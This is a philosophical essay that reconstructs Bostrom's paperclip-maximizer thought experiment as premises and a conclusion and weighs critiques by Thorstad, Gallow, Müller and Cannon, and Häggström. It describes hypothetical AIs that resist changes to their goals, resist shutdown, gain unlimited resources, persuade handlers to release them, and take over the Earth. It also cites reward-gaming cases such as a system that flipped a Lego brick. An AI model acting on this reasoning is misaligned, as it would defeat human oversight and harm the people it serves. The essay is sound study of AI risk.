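# The paperclip maximizer as an argument: its premises, its conclusion, and what the story adds

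## The paperclip story as Bostrom told it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Programmers build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It has no grudge against anyone, but people and the things they care about are made of matter that it could use for paperclips.

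The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the story in 2003, when he was at Oxford, and it has become a standard example in debates about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. Bostrom wrote about paperclips in several places and for different purposes, though people often cite the story as if it were one text with one point. Some details that readers now take for part of the original first appeared a decade later.

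### The paper of 2003

*Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a forum wiki entry, cites Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as the first description of the example. Bostrom had six pages to survey a large subject, and he warned readers to expect only a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas".

Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, by which he meant a mind that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either. They can do things that no single person could, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can have a conversation with "the scientific community".

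Bostrom first mentions paperclips in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and he gives two examples. The first is a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity, or some particular human, and which has no wish to free itself. The second has a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom claims here only that such a mind could exist, and the support he offers is that it seems perfectly possible. The passage doesn't describe anyone building the machine or the machine changing the Earth. The servant example supports the same point about motives, because humans are rarely willing slaves and we should not expect a machine to be like us in that respect either.

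The paperclips appear a second time three sections later, where Bostrom asks whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He warns that its makers might fail to give it philanthropy as its top goal. They might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Such a mistake could produce a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips, and which converts first the Earth, then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

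That is the whole story in its original form. Bostrom does not say what the mistake was, and he does not mention anyone dying or fighting back. He moves on at once to what he calls a subtler failure, a future that looks desirable but has lost something essential to human flourishing. The mistake in the paperclip story is presumably in what the system is trying to achieve, not in the wording of an order, because earlier in the paper he suggests that a superintelligence could help us work out what we really meant by a request.

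Readers who know only the story may also be surprised by Bostrom's conclusion that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. He reasons that it could then protect us from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons. On his website, Bostrom now describes the paper as a case for solving the "AI alignment problem" (roughly, how to give an AI the goals people would want it to have) before anyone creates a superintelligence.

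The section between the two paperclip passages does not mention paperclips, but it contains other material for an argument, including a claim about power. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled". It could kill other agents, change their minds or block their interference, so nobody could stop it from carrying out its top goal. Even a system on an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might persuade its handlers to release it.

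The other concerns the stability of goals. Suppose an agent with top goal X considers turning itself into an agent with top goal Y. It judges the change as it judges everything else, by how much X will result. An agent that pursues Y will usually bring about less X, so the original agent will usually reject the change. Bostrom presents this as good news, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. But the reasoning works for any X, so it also supports his earlier remark, made without argument, that the paperclip maker would resist a change of goal. Häggström (2021) applies the reasoning to the paperclip case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A machine considering a switch to ecosystem preservation will judge which goal leads to more paperclips, and in most situations it will stick with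 paperclips. Bostrom restricts the point to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, which human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have.

In 2003, Bostrom does not yet give a general reason why an agent with a harmless-sounding goal would take over a planet. He writes only that the machine has the goal "with the consequence that" it starts transforming the Earth.

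### The two theses of 2012

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) supplied that reason and stated the claim about motives more carefully. The paper depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it achieve a final goal. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are a final goal, and steel, electricity and factories are instrumental ones. "Want" here refers only to what the agent's choices aim at and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

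Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. The name refers to his picture of intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point of the graph. He defines intelligence fairly narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that has no room for a complicated goal, or an intelligent one that urgently wants to be unintelligent and so may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

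His instrumental convergence thesis is about means. Some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, which is the point about keeping one's goals from 2003 under a new name;
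- cognitive enhancement, because better thinking tends to produce better decisions;
- better technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants;
- resources, because matter and energy can serve almost any purpose.

The last of these fills the gap in the 2003 story. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to acquire matter and energy, as does a machine with nearly any other goal. Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill out a tax return, though many have good instrumental reasons to do it.

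Paperclips are now one example among several. Bostrom mentions an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), one that calculates the decimals of pi forever, and one that maximizes the number of paperclips in its "future lightcone", meaning all the space and time it could ever affect. He also claims, as the 2003 paper did not, that an AI with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

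Bostrom concludes only that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with such a goal would leave human interests alone, since in many situations it would have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. He adds that an agent may not have reason to expand endlessly if it has rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to expand easily.

### The factory of 2014

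Most people retell the version in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", opens with a general argument that draws on the two theses and on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder can do as it likes with the world. The argument mentions paperclips briefly, in brackets, as an example of a goal an AI might have, alongside calculating the decimals of pi and counting grains of sand. The full story comes later in the chapter, in a list of ways an AI project could fail so badly that nobody gets a second try.

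In this telling the AI is "designed to manage production in a factory", and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then larger and larger chunks of the observable universe, into paperclips.

The 2014 version adds the factory. The 2003 text has no factory manager and no ordinary job for which someone wanted the machine. The cause of the trouble also changes. In 2003 the paperclip goal was itself the result of a big mistake, and Bostrom introduced it as an example of an arbitrary thing to want. In 2014 he does not mention a mistake by the programmers, and making a lot of paperclips is a natural enough aim for a system that runs a paperclip factory. The fault now seems to lie in giving a very powerful agent a sensible-looking target with no upper limit. The end product changes too, from facilities for making paperclips to the paperclips themselves.

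Bostrom uses the new version to illustrate infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and so closes off humanity's future. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of this part of the book, lists two examples: the paperclip AI and an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The second AI turns the Solar System into a computer. Its answer is harmless and exactly what people asked for, but building the hardware does all the damage. Bostrom notes that the paperclip case is less clear-cut. The factories are infrastructure, but the surplus paperclips are an example of a different failure, "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the terms of its goal in a way its programmers never intended.

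Bostrom then changes the goal to see whether the trouble goes away. Suppose the AI has to make at least one million paperclips. A reasonable agent is never completely certain of an empirical fact, so even after making them it sees a tiny chance that it has miscounted. If nothing else matters to it, making a few more is worth the effort. Suppose instead it has to make exactly one million. It now has no use for extra paperclips, but it can keep counting and inspecting the ones it has, and build more computers to look for errors. A 2012 footnote already described a similar agent, which wants 32 paperclips and never stops checking them. Bostrom does not claim that every limited goal must end this way. He allows that an AI with a special kind of motivation, or a goal that penalizes large effects on the world, might avoid it, but he warns that people will believe they have found a fix long before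 they have one.

Later retellings tend to combine the versions. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, starts with a system tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output, as in the book, and ends with the 2003 sentence about manufacturing facilities. In Angela Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), the machine begins by collecting paperclips, makes itself smarter, and goes on to buy and steal them. Bostrom has varied the plot too. In an interview for the Oxford University Press blog, the machine may want to eliminate humans so that they cannot switch it off, a motive that neither of the 2003 passages mentions. He has since said that the example stands for a wider class of failures, so he may not have thought the details mattered much, but they affect what the story proves.

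### Restating the story as an argument

A story relates events, while an argument gives some claims, the premises, as reasons to accept another claim, the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are all true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are all true. Validity depends only on how the premises relate to the conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises.

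Bostrom's materials can be used to build a valid argument that the paperclip machine resists changes to its goal. The premises are that every agent with a clear top goal resists changes to that goal, and that the paperclip machine has a clear top goal. The argument is not sound, because the first premise is too strong. Bostrom's own 2012 paper describes situations in which an agent would have reason to alter its final goals, for instance to convince a potential partner that it will keep its side of a bargain. Limiting the premise to most situations makes it more plausible, but the conclusion must then be limited in the same way.

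Other inferences are invalid. Even if a superintelligence could have a worthless goal, it does not follow that the first superintelligence will have one, or even that it probably will. Someone who accepts the first paperclip passage of 2003 and thinks it establishes the second passage has made roughly this inference.

This is the main reason to restate the story as numbered premises and a conclusion, which philosophers call a reconstruction. When Bostrom writes that the machine has its goal "with the consequence that" it consumes the Earth, readers have to supply the connection themselves, and they may supply different ones. One reader may assume the machine needs the metal, and another that it is trying to avoid being switched off. A third may accept the step because the story moves quickly. Once the connection is written as a premise, a critic can say exactly which claim she rejects, and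 a defender has to say which claims he needs.

Bostrom never set the story out in this form. The pieces come from different sections of one paper, a second paper nine years later, and a book. Anyone who reconstructs the story has to choose which pieces to include and how strong to make each one, so an objection may target a premise that Bostrom never wrote.

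## The story written out as premises and a conclusion

Bostrom's three texts contain the pieces of the following argument. From the fourth line on, "it" is the particular machine in the story.

1. Capability: people can build a superintelligence.
2. Orthogonality: a superintelligence can have more or less any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible.
3. Goal: this superintelligence has that goal, and no other final goal that limits it.
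4. Convergence: in its situation, gaining resources and preventing interference serve that goal.
5. Pursuit: it does what it expects to serve its goal best.
6. Power: it can do so against human resistance.

Conclusion: it turns the Earth into paperclip production, and people do not survive.

Capability is just as true if the machine takes a century to build. In 2003 Bostrom claimed only that there was no good reason to dismiss the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. He also suggested that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years. A sudden jump would leave people less time to react, which matters for Power.

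The orthogonality premise here applies only to superintelligences. Bostrom's own thesis is broader and says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The argument needs only one of these combinations to be possible, a superintelligence whose final goal is making paperclips. Someone who doubts the general thesis could still accept that.

Goal allows the machine to have other final goals, as long as they are too weak to hold it back. Bostrom's 2003 phrase was "sole goal", and a human case shows why other goals matter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A paperclip machine with scruples like these might leave the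 Earth alone, but the scruples would have to be strong. Thorstad also describes "rapid swamping", in which an agent counts human disempowerment as bad but values an achievable amount of something else even more. If a machine slightly disliked killing people and valued every extra paperclip as much as the last, the value of the extra paperclips would eventually outweigh the dislike.

The goal must also last, since a machine that stopped pursuing paperclips after a week would not convert a planet into them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, takes Bostrom to suppose that a superintelligent AI could have final goals that are "dynamically stable and overwhelming", and draws attention to the words "could be". The possibility of such a machine is part of Orthogonality, and Goal adds the claim that the machine in the story is one.

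The Convergence premise is narrower than Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, because it covers only the goal of making paperclips, while the thesis covers a wide range of final goals. That goal suits the argument because it has no upper limit and paperclips are made of matter. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

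Gallow also shows how the word "serve" can mislead, since something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Convergence has to be a claim about what is worth pursuing after the machine accounts for the paperclips it would lose by making the effort.

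Pursuit connects the goal to behaviour. It treats the paperclip maximizer as a standard rational agent from decision theory, which chooses the available action with the highest expected value by its own standards. Thorstad notes that real artificial agents may not fit this model. Gallow mentions a more basic doubt, that an intelligent system may not need desires at all, since most machines that perform tasks for us have desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Both set these doubts aside to argue about something else, but anyone who relies on Pursuit has to answer them.

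The premise Power concerns only human resistance, so it is weaker than Bostrom's suggestion that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled. He based that suggestion on the machine's superior planning and on the technologies it could develop, which he thought likely to include weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power".

The conclusion is that the machine turns the planet into machinery and that people die as a result. Bostrom's 2003 sentence contains only the first half. The second half follows because people cannot live on a planet whose farmland, water and air have become machinery, and they have nowhere else to go, which is too obvious to list as a premise. The machine would not have to kill anyone just to prevent interference, since it might persuade people or block them instead.

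### Dropping the premises one at a time

To test whether the argument needs a premise, we can suppose that the premise is false and the others are true, then try to describe a world in which the conclusion is false. If there is such a world, the argument is invalid without that premise.

Capability and Orthogonality make no difference in this test, because Goal already describes a superintelligence that exists and aims at paperclips, and whatever exists is possible. (One such machine would prove only the part of Orthogonality about paperclips, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the rest.) Nobody has built the machine in the story, so Goal is a supposition, and Capability and Orthogonality are reasons to think it worth making.

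Without the Goal premise, the machine might run a paperclip factory and care far more about human lives than about paperclips. It could make more paperclips by seizing the Earth, but it would just run the factory well instead, because that best serves all its goals together.

Without Convergence, conquest might be a poor way to get paperclips. A slightly changed version of a story by Häggström gives an example. In the original, a stronger AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine obeys, the stronger AI will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip that turns up. The machine works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its own goal. Suppose instead that the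 stronger AI demands only that the machine leave the Earth alone. The machine keeps its goal, does what serves that goal best, and could still defeat any human resistance, but people survive. The Earth contains enough iron for something like 10<sup>27</sup> one-gram paperclips, ten billion times as many as the heap, but the machine still does better by accepting the heap, because the stronger AI would smash it if it refused.

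Without Pursuit, the machine might choose only from a fixed list of factory decisions, such as how much wire to order and when to service the presses. It would always pick the option that leads to the most paperclips. If asked, it could explain that seizing the world's steel would lead to far more, but that isn't one of its options. One might object that such a machine doesn't really have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If a goal is just whatever an agent's choices aim at, having a goal already involves some degree of pursuit. But Pursuit also rules out aiming at something half-heartedly, as people often do.

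If Power is false, the machine may still try to turn the planet into paperclips, because it calculates that even a small chance of success justifies the attempt, but its operators cut the electricity in time. The incident is alarming but adds few paperclips. A machine that foresaw its defeat might make more paperclips by staying in its factory, so Power also affects whether Convergence is true.

### Taking resources or trading for them

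The argument needs all four of these premises, but they may not be enough. Convergence, as worded above, is the claim that gaining resources serves the goal, and a machine could gain them by trade, as people do every day. All six premises could be true in a world where the machine becomes extremely rich by making paperclips and buys its supplies from several billion people.

To exclude that world, the argument needs the claim that using people's resources serves the goal better than trading with them. This is a comparison between numbers of paperclips. Let R be the number the machine could expect to make out of everything people now own, occupy and consist of. Let C be the number it would expect to lose by fighting for all that, and L the number it would expect to gain by leaving people alone and trading with them. Taking is better than trading when

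R − C > L.

The six premises do not settle whether this is so. If Power is true, the machine can win, but winning might be expensive.

In the story, R is enormous, because the machine cannot finish converting the Earth while people live on it. L depends largely on human work, and a machine that outperforms people in practically every field could build equipment to do that work. Economists' principle of comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. But the principle assumes that each side keeps what it owns, and the question here is whether the machine has a reason to let people keep their property.

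C is harder to estimate. It would be small for a machine as far ahead of everyone as Bostrom imagines, but it could be large at first, while the machine still depended on people for electricity and spare parts. The machine might then trade for decades before it took anything by force. That would only delay the outcome the argument predicts, unless people used the time to make themselves harder to defeat. In the Kebnekaise story, the paperclip machine accepts a bargain because the other party can destroy it. People who could not destroy the machine would have to hope that L was large.

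The simplest approach is to build this claim into Convergence. The stronger premise is that taking the Earth's resources, including those people live on, and preventing interference serve the goal better than anything else the machine could do. The argument is then valid, given that a superintelligence can recognise its best option. The machine has no goal that would hold it back, so by Pursuit it tries to take the Earth, and by Power it succeeds. But the stronger premise is harder to defend, because a critic needs to find only one better alternative to refute it.

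Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's general thesis. Bostrom argues that because certain things would help agents with many different goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that an argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that agents are likely to pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that most people pursue money, but few rob banks for it and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. The gap is fairly small for the paperclip machine, because the story gives it an unlimited goal and nothing else that matters enough to stop it. Those features are specific to the example, so the story does not show that other agents would go to the same lengths.

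### Three conclusions

People use the paperclip story to support three different conclusions, which do not all need the same premises.

The possibility conclusion is that a superintelligence could have a goal that is worthless or harmful to people. If "could" means "could in principle", as it does in Bostrom's thesis, this follows from Orthogonality and the uncontroversial claim that a universe of paperclips would be worthless to people, and the argument does not need Capability. If it means that engineers could actually build such a machine, Capability and Orthogonality together are not enough. People can build a bridge across a wide river, and a bridge can in principle consist entirely of glass, but it does not follow that people can build a glass bridge across a wide river.

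The conditional conclusion is that if someone built a superintelligence with the paperclip goal, the result would be catastrophe. The Goal premise, including its condition that no other final goal limits the paperclip goal, becomes the "if" clause, and the argument relies on Convergence, Pursuit and Power. Someone can accept this conclusion while thinking that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, or that no engineer would be careless enough to give it such a goal.

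The default conclusion is that catastrophe is the likely result of building superintelligence unless its builders take special care. Hardly anyone expects a real system to want paperclips, so Goal has to be replaced with the claim that, without special care, a superintelligence will probably end up with a goal for which something like Convergence is true. Pursuit and Power, which could be stipulated in the story, must also be probable for real systems. Orthogonality cannot establish this replacement for Goal, because it is only about which goals are possible.

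Bostrom's 2014 chapter on doom as the default outcome does not set out the full argument. Gallow remarks in a footnote that a careful argument for the claim is "never explicitly formulated". Bostrom writes only that we can begin to see the outlines of one, and he marks most of his claims as speculative. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is less cautious. It calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. This differs from Bostrom's sense of "default" because the exception is a halt imposed by governments, not extra care by the builders.

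Gallow doubts the step from Orthogonality to the claim that a superintelligence's desires will be unpredictable unless someone designs them carefully. He suggests that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of countless other things. This is a reasonable doubt about arbitrary goals, but it is less reassuring about the factory in Bostrom's 2014 version, where the machine wants roughly what its owners built it to want and the problem is that it never stops. Even granting that the desires are random, Gallow finds only weak support for the default conclusion, because most of Bostrom's instrumental goals are not likely choices for an agent with random desires.

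Defenders of the default conclusion usually argue from how engineers train AI systems, and Thorstad reviews two of their reasons. The first is that designers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release. The system learned to turn the red brick on its end and let it fall. The second reason is that a system may learn a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in other situations. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

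Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but he thinks it is a long way from misplaced bricks to a superintelligence that would sacrifice humanity, and he notes that many of the examples come from very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that a model can identify which answer people would find acceptable, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a system could have that ability and still act otherwise.

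### An argument with no story in it

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues for something close to the default conclusion without telling a story. His argument has six steps, all about the period up to 2070. The table pairs each step with its nearest counterpart in the paperclip argument.

| Carlsmith's step | Nearest paperclip premise |
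|---|---|
| 1. People can build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power over people would do for them | Capability |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | None |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | Goal, turned into a claim about real systems |
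| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | Convergence and Pursuit |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Power |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | None, because the story leaves this judgement to the reader |

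Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true, and multiplies the results. For example, six steps at 60 per cent each (not his figures) would give just under 5 per cent for the whole argument. His own total was about 5 per cent in April 2021, which he called highly unstable, and he had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on the idea that AI systems maximize anything, and he doesn't need one machine to dominate the world, since many systems could together disempower humanity. An objection that applies only to maximizers may therefore refute the paperclip argument but not his. He also has to explain why anyone would build and deploy dangerous systems, which the 2003 story attributes to "a big mistake". But each step toward his conclusion is a matter of degree, so readers can't check the conclusion the way they can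 check whether the paperclip conclusion follows from its premises.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The tests above assumed that "superintelligence" has the same meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that its meaning changes within the usual case for AI risk. They reduce the case to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

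Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true under a suitable meaning of "intelligence", but that the two premises need different meanings. The singularity claim is about general intelligence of the kind people have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal and does not include reflecting on whether the goal is a good one. An argument that shifts between two meanings of a word is invalid even if its premises are true. For example, a feather is light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it does not follow that no feather is dark. Müller and Cannon add that the argument still fails if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the instrumental part.

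Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life. If the intelligence in both premises is general, a superintelligence should be able to do the same. To deny this, a defender would have to claim that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect, revise and act, so the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

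Now suppose that the intelligence is instrumental. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they threaten nobody. A chess program optimizes its moves within what Müller and Cannon call a frame, and it has no information about anything beyond the board. In an example they take from Omohundro, a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess works out that it needs more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival. The computer becomes dangerous only once it moves outside the frame of chess moves and considers the wider world. But moving between frames is a mark of general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also reflect on its goals.

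Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved Go program. Defenders of the usual argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that bribing its opponent would work, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that one should keep promises. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first set of realisations but not the second.

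Müller and Cannon consider two further repairs. A defender could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting. They object that nobody has stated or justified this assumption as part of the argument. A defender could also say that a machine might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They reply that this claim would need its own defence, and that the argument would then no longer need orthogonality. They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument of this kind for existential risk, though they admit that they may be wrong and that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage.

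The charge of invalidity does not apply to the argument from the six premises. Capability, Orthogonality and Goal all use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's broad sense, so its meaning doesn't shift between them. AlphaGo is not a counterexample, because Bostrom's definition excludes it along with Deep Blue. The conditional conclusion doesn't use Orthogonality. Müller and Cannon's claim about general intelligence is still a serious reason to doubt that Orthogonality is true of a superintelligence in the broad sense. It is also a reason to doubt Goal, since a machine that reasoned its way out of wanting paperclips might do so before it had used up the Earth.

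### Häggström's reply

In his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström claims that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The paperclip machine needs to be very good at achieving its goal, and Müller and Cannon define instrumental intelligence as that ability. Even in the Kebnekaise story, the machine gives up its goal because it expects more paperclips as a result. Häggström says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal.

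He considers the four claims that Müller and Cannon offer to defenders. He rejects the claim that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He also rejects the claim that it could revise its goals without acting on the revision, because in AI research an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and allows that human experience may suggest that more intelligent creatures do so more often. He relies on the remaining claim, that it would rarely revise those goals. His reason is that it would judge any proposed change by its present goal.

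His answer to the charge of arbitrariness depends on two senses of the word "accessible", which Müller and Cannon use for the thoughts a machine can have. A thought may be accessible because the machine can consider whether it is true, or because the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. But greater intelligence can make a conclusion less accessible in the second sense, as a very intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and killing all humans would leave the number of wins unchanged, then the claim is false and the Go machine is right to reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well accept the claim and carry on, because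 reducing suffering is not its goal.

This is a good reply to the question about frames. The machine can consider anything beyond the Go board, but it acts on what it finds there only when this bears on winning. That line is not arbitrary. Häggström also doesn't need his larger claim that all intelligence is instrumental. For the six premises, it is enough that an agent can understand a moral claim without being motivated by it.

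Häggström's argument is weaker where it depends on definitions. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip machine couldn't move beyond paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the paperclip goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This protects the conditional conclusion, but only by limiting the "if" clause to machines that such reasons would never persuade. Someone arguing for the default conclusion would then need evidence, which a definition cannot provide, that real systems are likely to be like that.

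Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" in his answer to Lindenfors, which assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. They might not be if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but he does not claim to refute it. He points out that Müller and Cannon's version of the argument concludes only that there is a risk, and some risk remains as long as the Tall Order might be false. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent. That is a large risk, but it is too small to support the default conclusion, which requires catastrophe to be likely.

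## The view that the story is an illustration, and what it illustrates

Bostrom usually describes the story as an example, whereas restating it as premises and a conclusion treats it as an attempted proof. If he is right, an objection to the story weakens his wider case only if it also applies to the general claim the story illustrates. People disagree about what that claim is, and Bostrom himself has used the story to illustrate more than one.

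### What Bostrom has said about the example

Bostrom already used the word "example" in 2003. He introduced paperclips with "such as", as one instance of a completely arbitrary goal, and three sections later he wrote "to return to the earlier example". The phrase "cartoonish sketch" from the same paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes the whole paper and the reason he gave for it was lack of space.

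In August 2014, a few weeks after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Bostrom explained the story over Skype to a reporter from Salon. The line "It doesn't have to be paper clips" in the article is the reporter's wording, not Bostrom's, but it fits what Bostrom did next. He changed the goal, first to making people smile and then to making them happy.

Bostrom stated this view most clearly in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford's book of interviews about AI. Ford asked him whether a system that turns the universe into paperclips was a good way to explain the alignment problem. Bostrom called the example "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures" and "a cartoon example". He then told a longer version than the one in his own book. The AI that runs the factory is dumb at first. As it gets smarter, the factory runs better, and the pleased owner wants more progress.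 Eventually the AI realises that it could get more paperclips by taking control away from humans and turning the planet into paperclips, or into space probes that would make more elsewhere. The owner's early satisfaction fits the category Bostrom had in mind, in which a system does well for a while and then gets out of control.

Bostrom then told Ford that "you could substitute almost any other goal you want for paperclips." Maximizing that goal would stamp out people and the things they care about as a side effect, he said, unless someone had specified it very carefully.

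### Illustration and prediction

An author who calls the paperclip story an illustration has to support the general claim somewhere else. The story is like the triangle a geometry teacher draws while proving that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. The drawing isn't evidence for the theorem, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how accurate the drawing is.

Someone who reads the story as an illustration doesn't have to think its literal outcome is likely. Suppose, just for the arithmetic, that there is a 10 per cent chance the first superintelligence will have a worthless goal, and that there are a million such goals, all equally likely. The chance that its goal will be to make paperclips is then one in ten million. Someone who believed this could be very worried about superintelligence without worrying about paperclips at all.

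An illustration still has to be a real instance of the claim. If a critic showed that a paperclip machine would do better by trading with people than by seizing their land, Bostrom could choose another example, but he would have to explain why it didn't have the same fault.

His 2014 book does make a general claim. The chapter on doom sketches an argument for fearing that catastrophe is the default outcome, and paperclips appear in it only in brackets. Removing that mention would make the argument neither stronger nor weaker. It is therefore fair to call the paperclips only an illustration, but that doesn't answer someone who doubts the chapter's argument.

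Someone can claim that doom is the default outcome without predicting it, since people might take the special care needed to avert it. In May 2015 Bostrom told The Register, in *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, that "both outcomes are on the table, the extremely good and the extremely bad". He added that there was a good chance of a utopian future "if we get our act together".

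By 2026 Bostrom was calling himself a "fretful optimist" in an interview with *Wired*, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. He had just written a working paper arguing that advanced AI may be worth building even though it could cause human extinction. He told *Wired* that the paper is about what would be best for people alive now. He thinks their life expectancy would rise even if the technology is quite risky.

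Bostrom also says that later events have supported his general worry. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he told Max Raskin that much of his work is about how things could go wrong, and that sadly it still looks plausible. He said that now that AI is closer, there do seem to be big difficulties with alignment, which he called "an unfortunate vindication". Raskin did not ask about paperclips, and Bostrom did not bring them up. Evidence about the difficulties engineers meet is the right kind of support for the general claim, but a remark in an interview only points towards such evidence.

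### Motives unlike ours

Ough's chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* describes the story as "illustrating the risk posed by powerful AI". Few people would disagree, but the description doesn't identify which claim about the risk the story illustrates.

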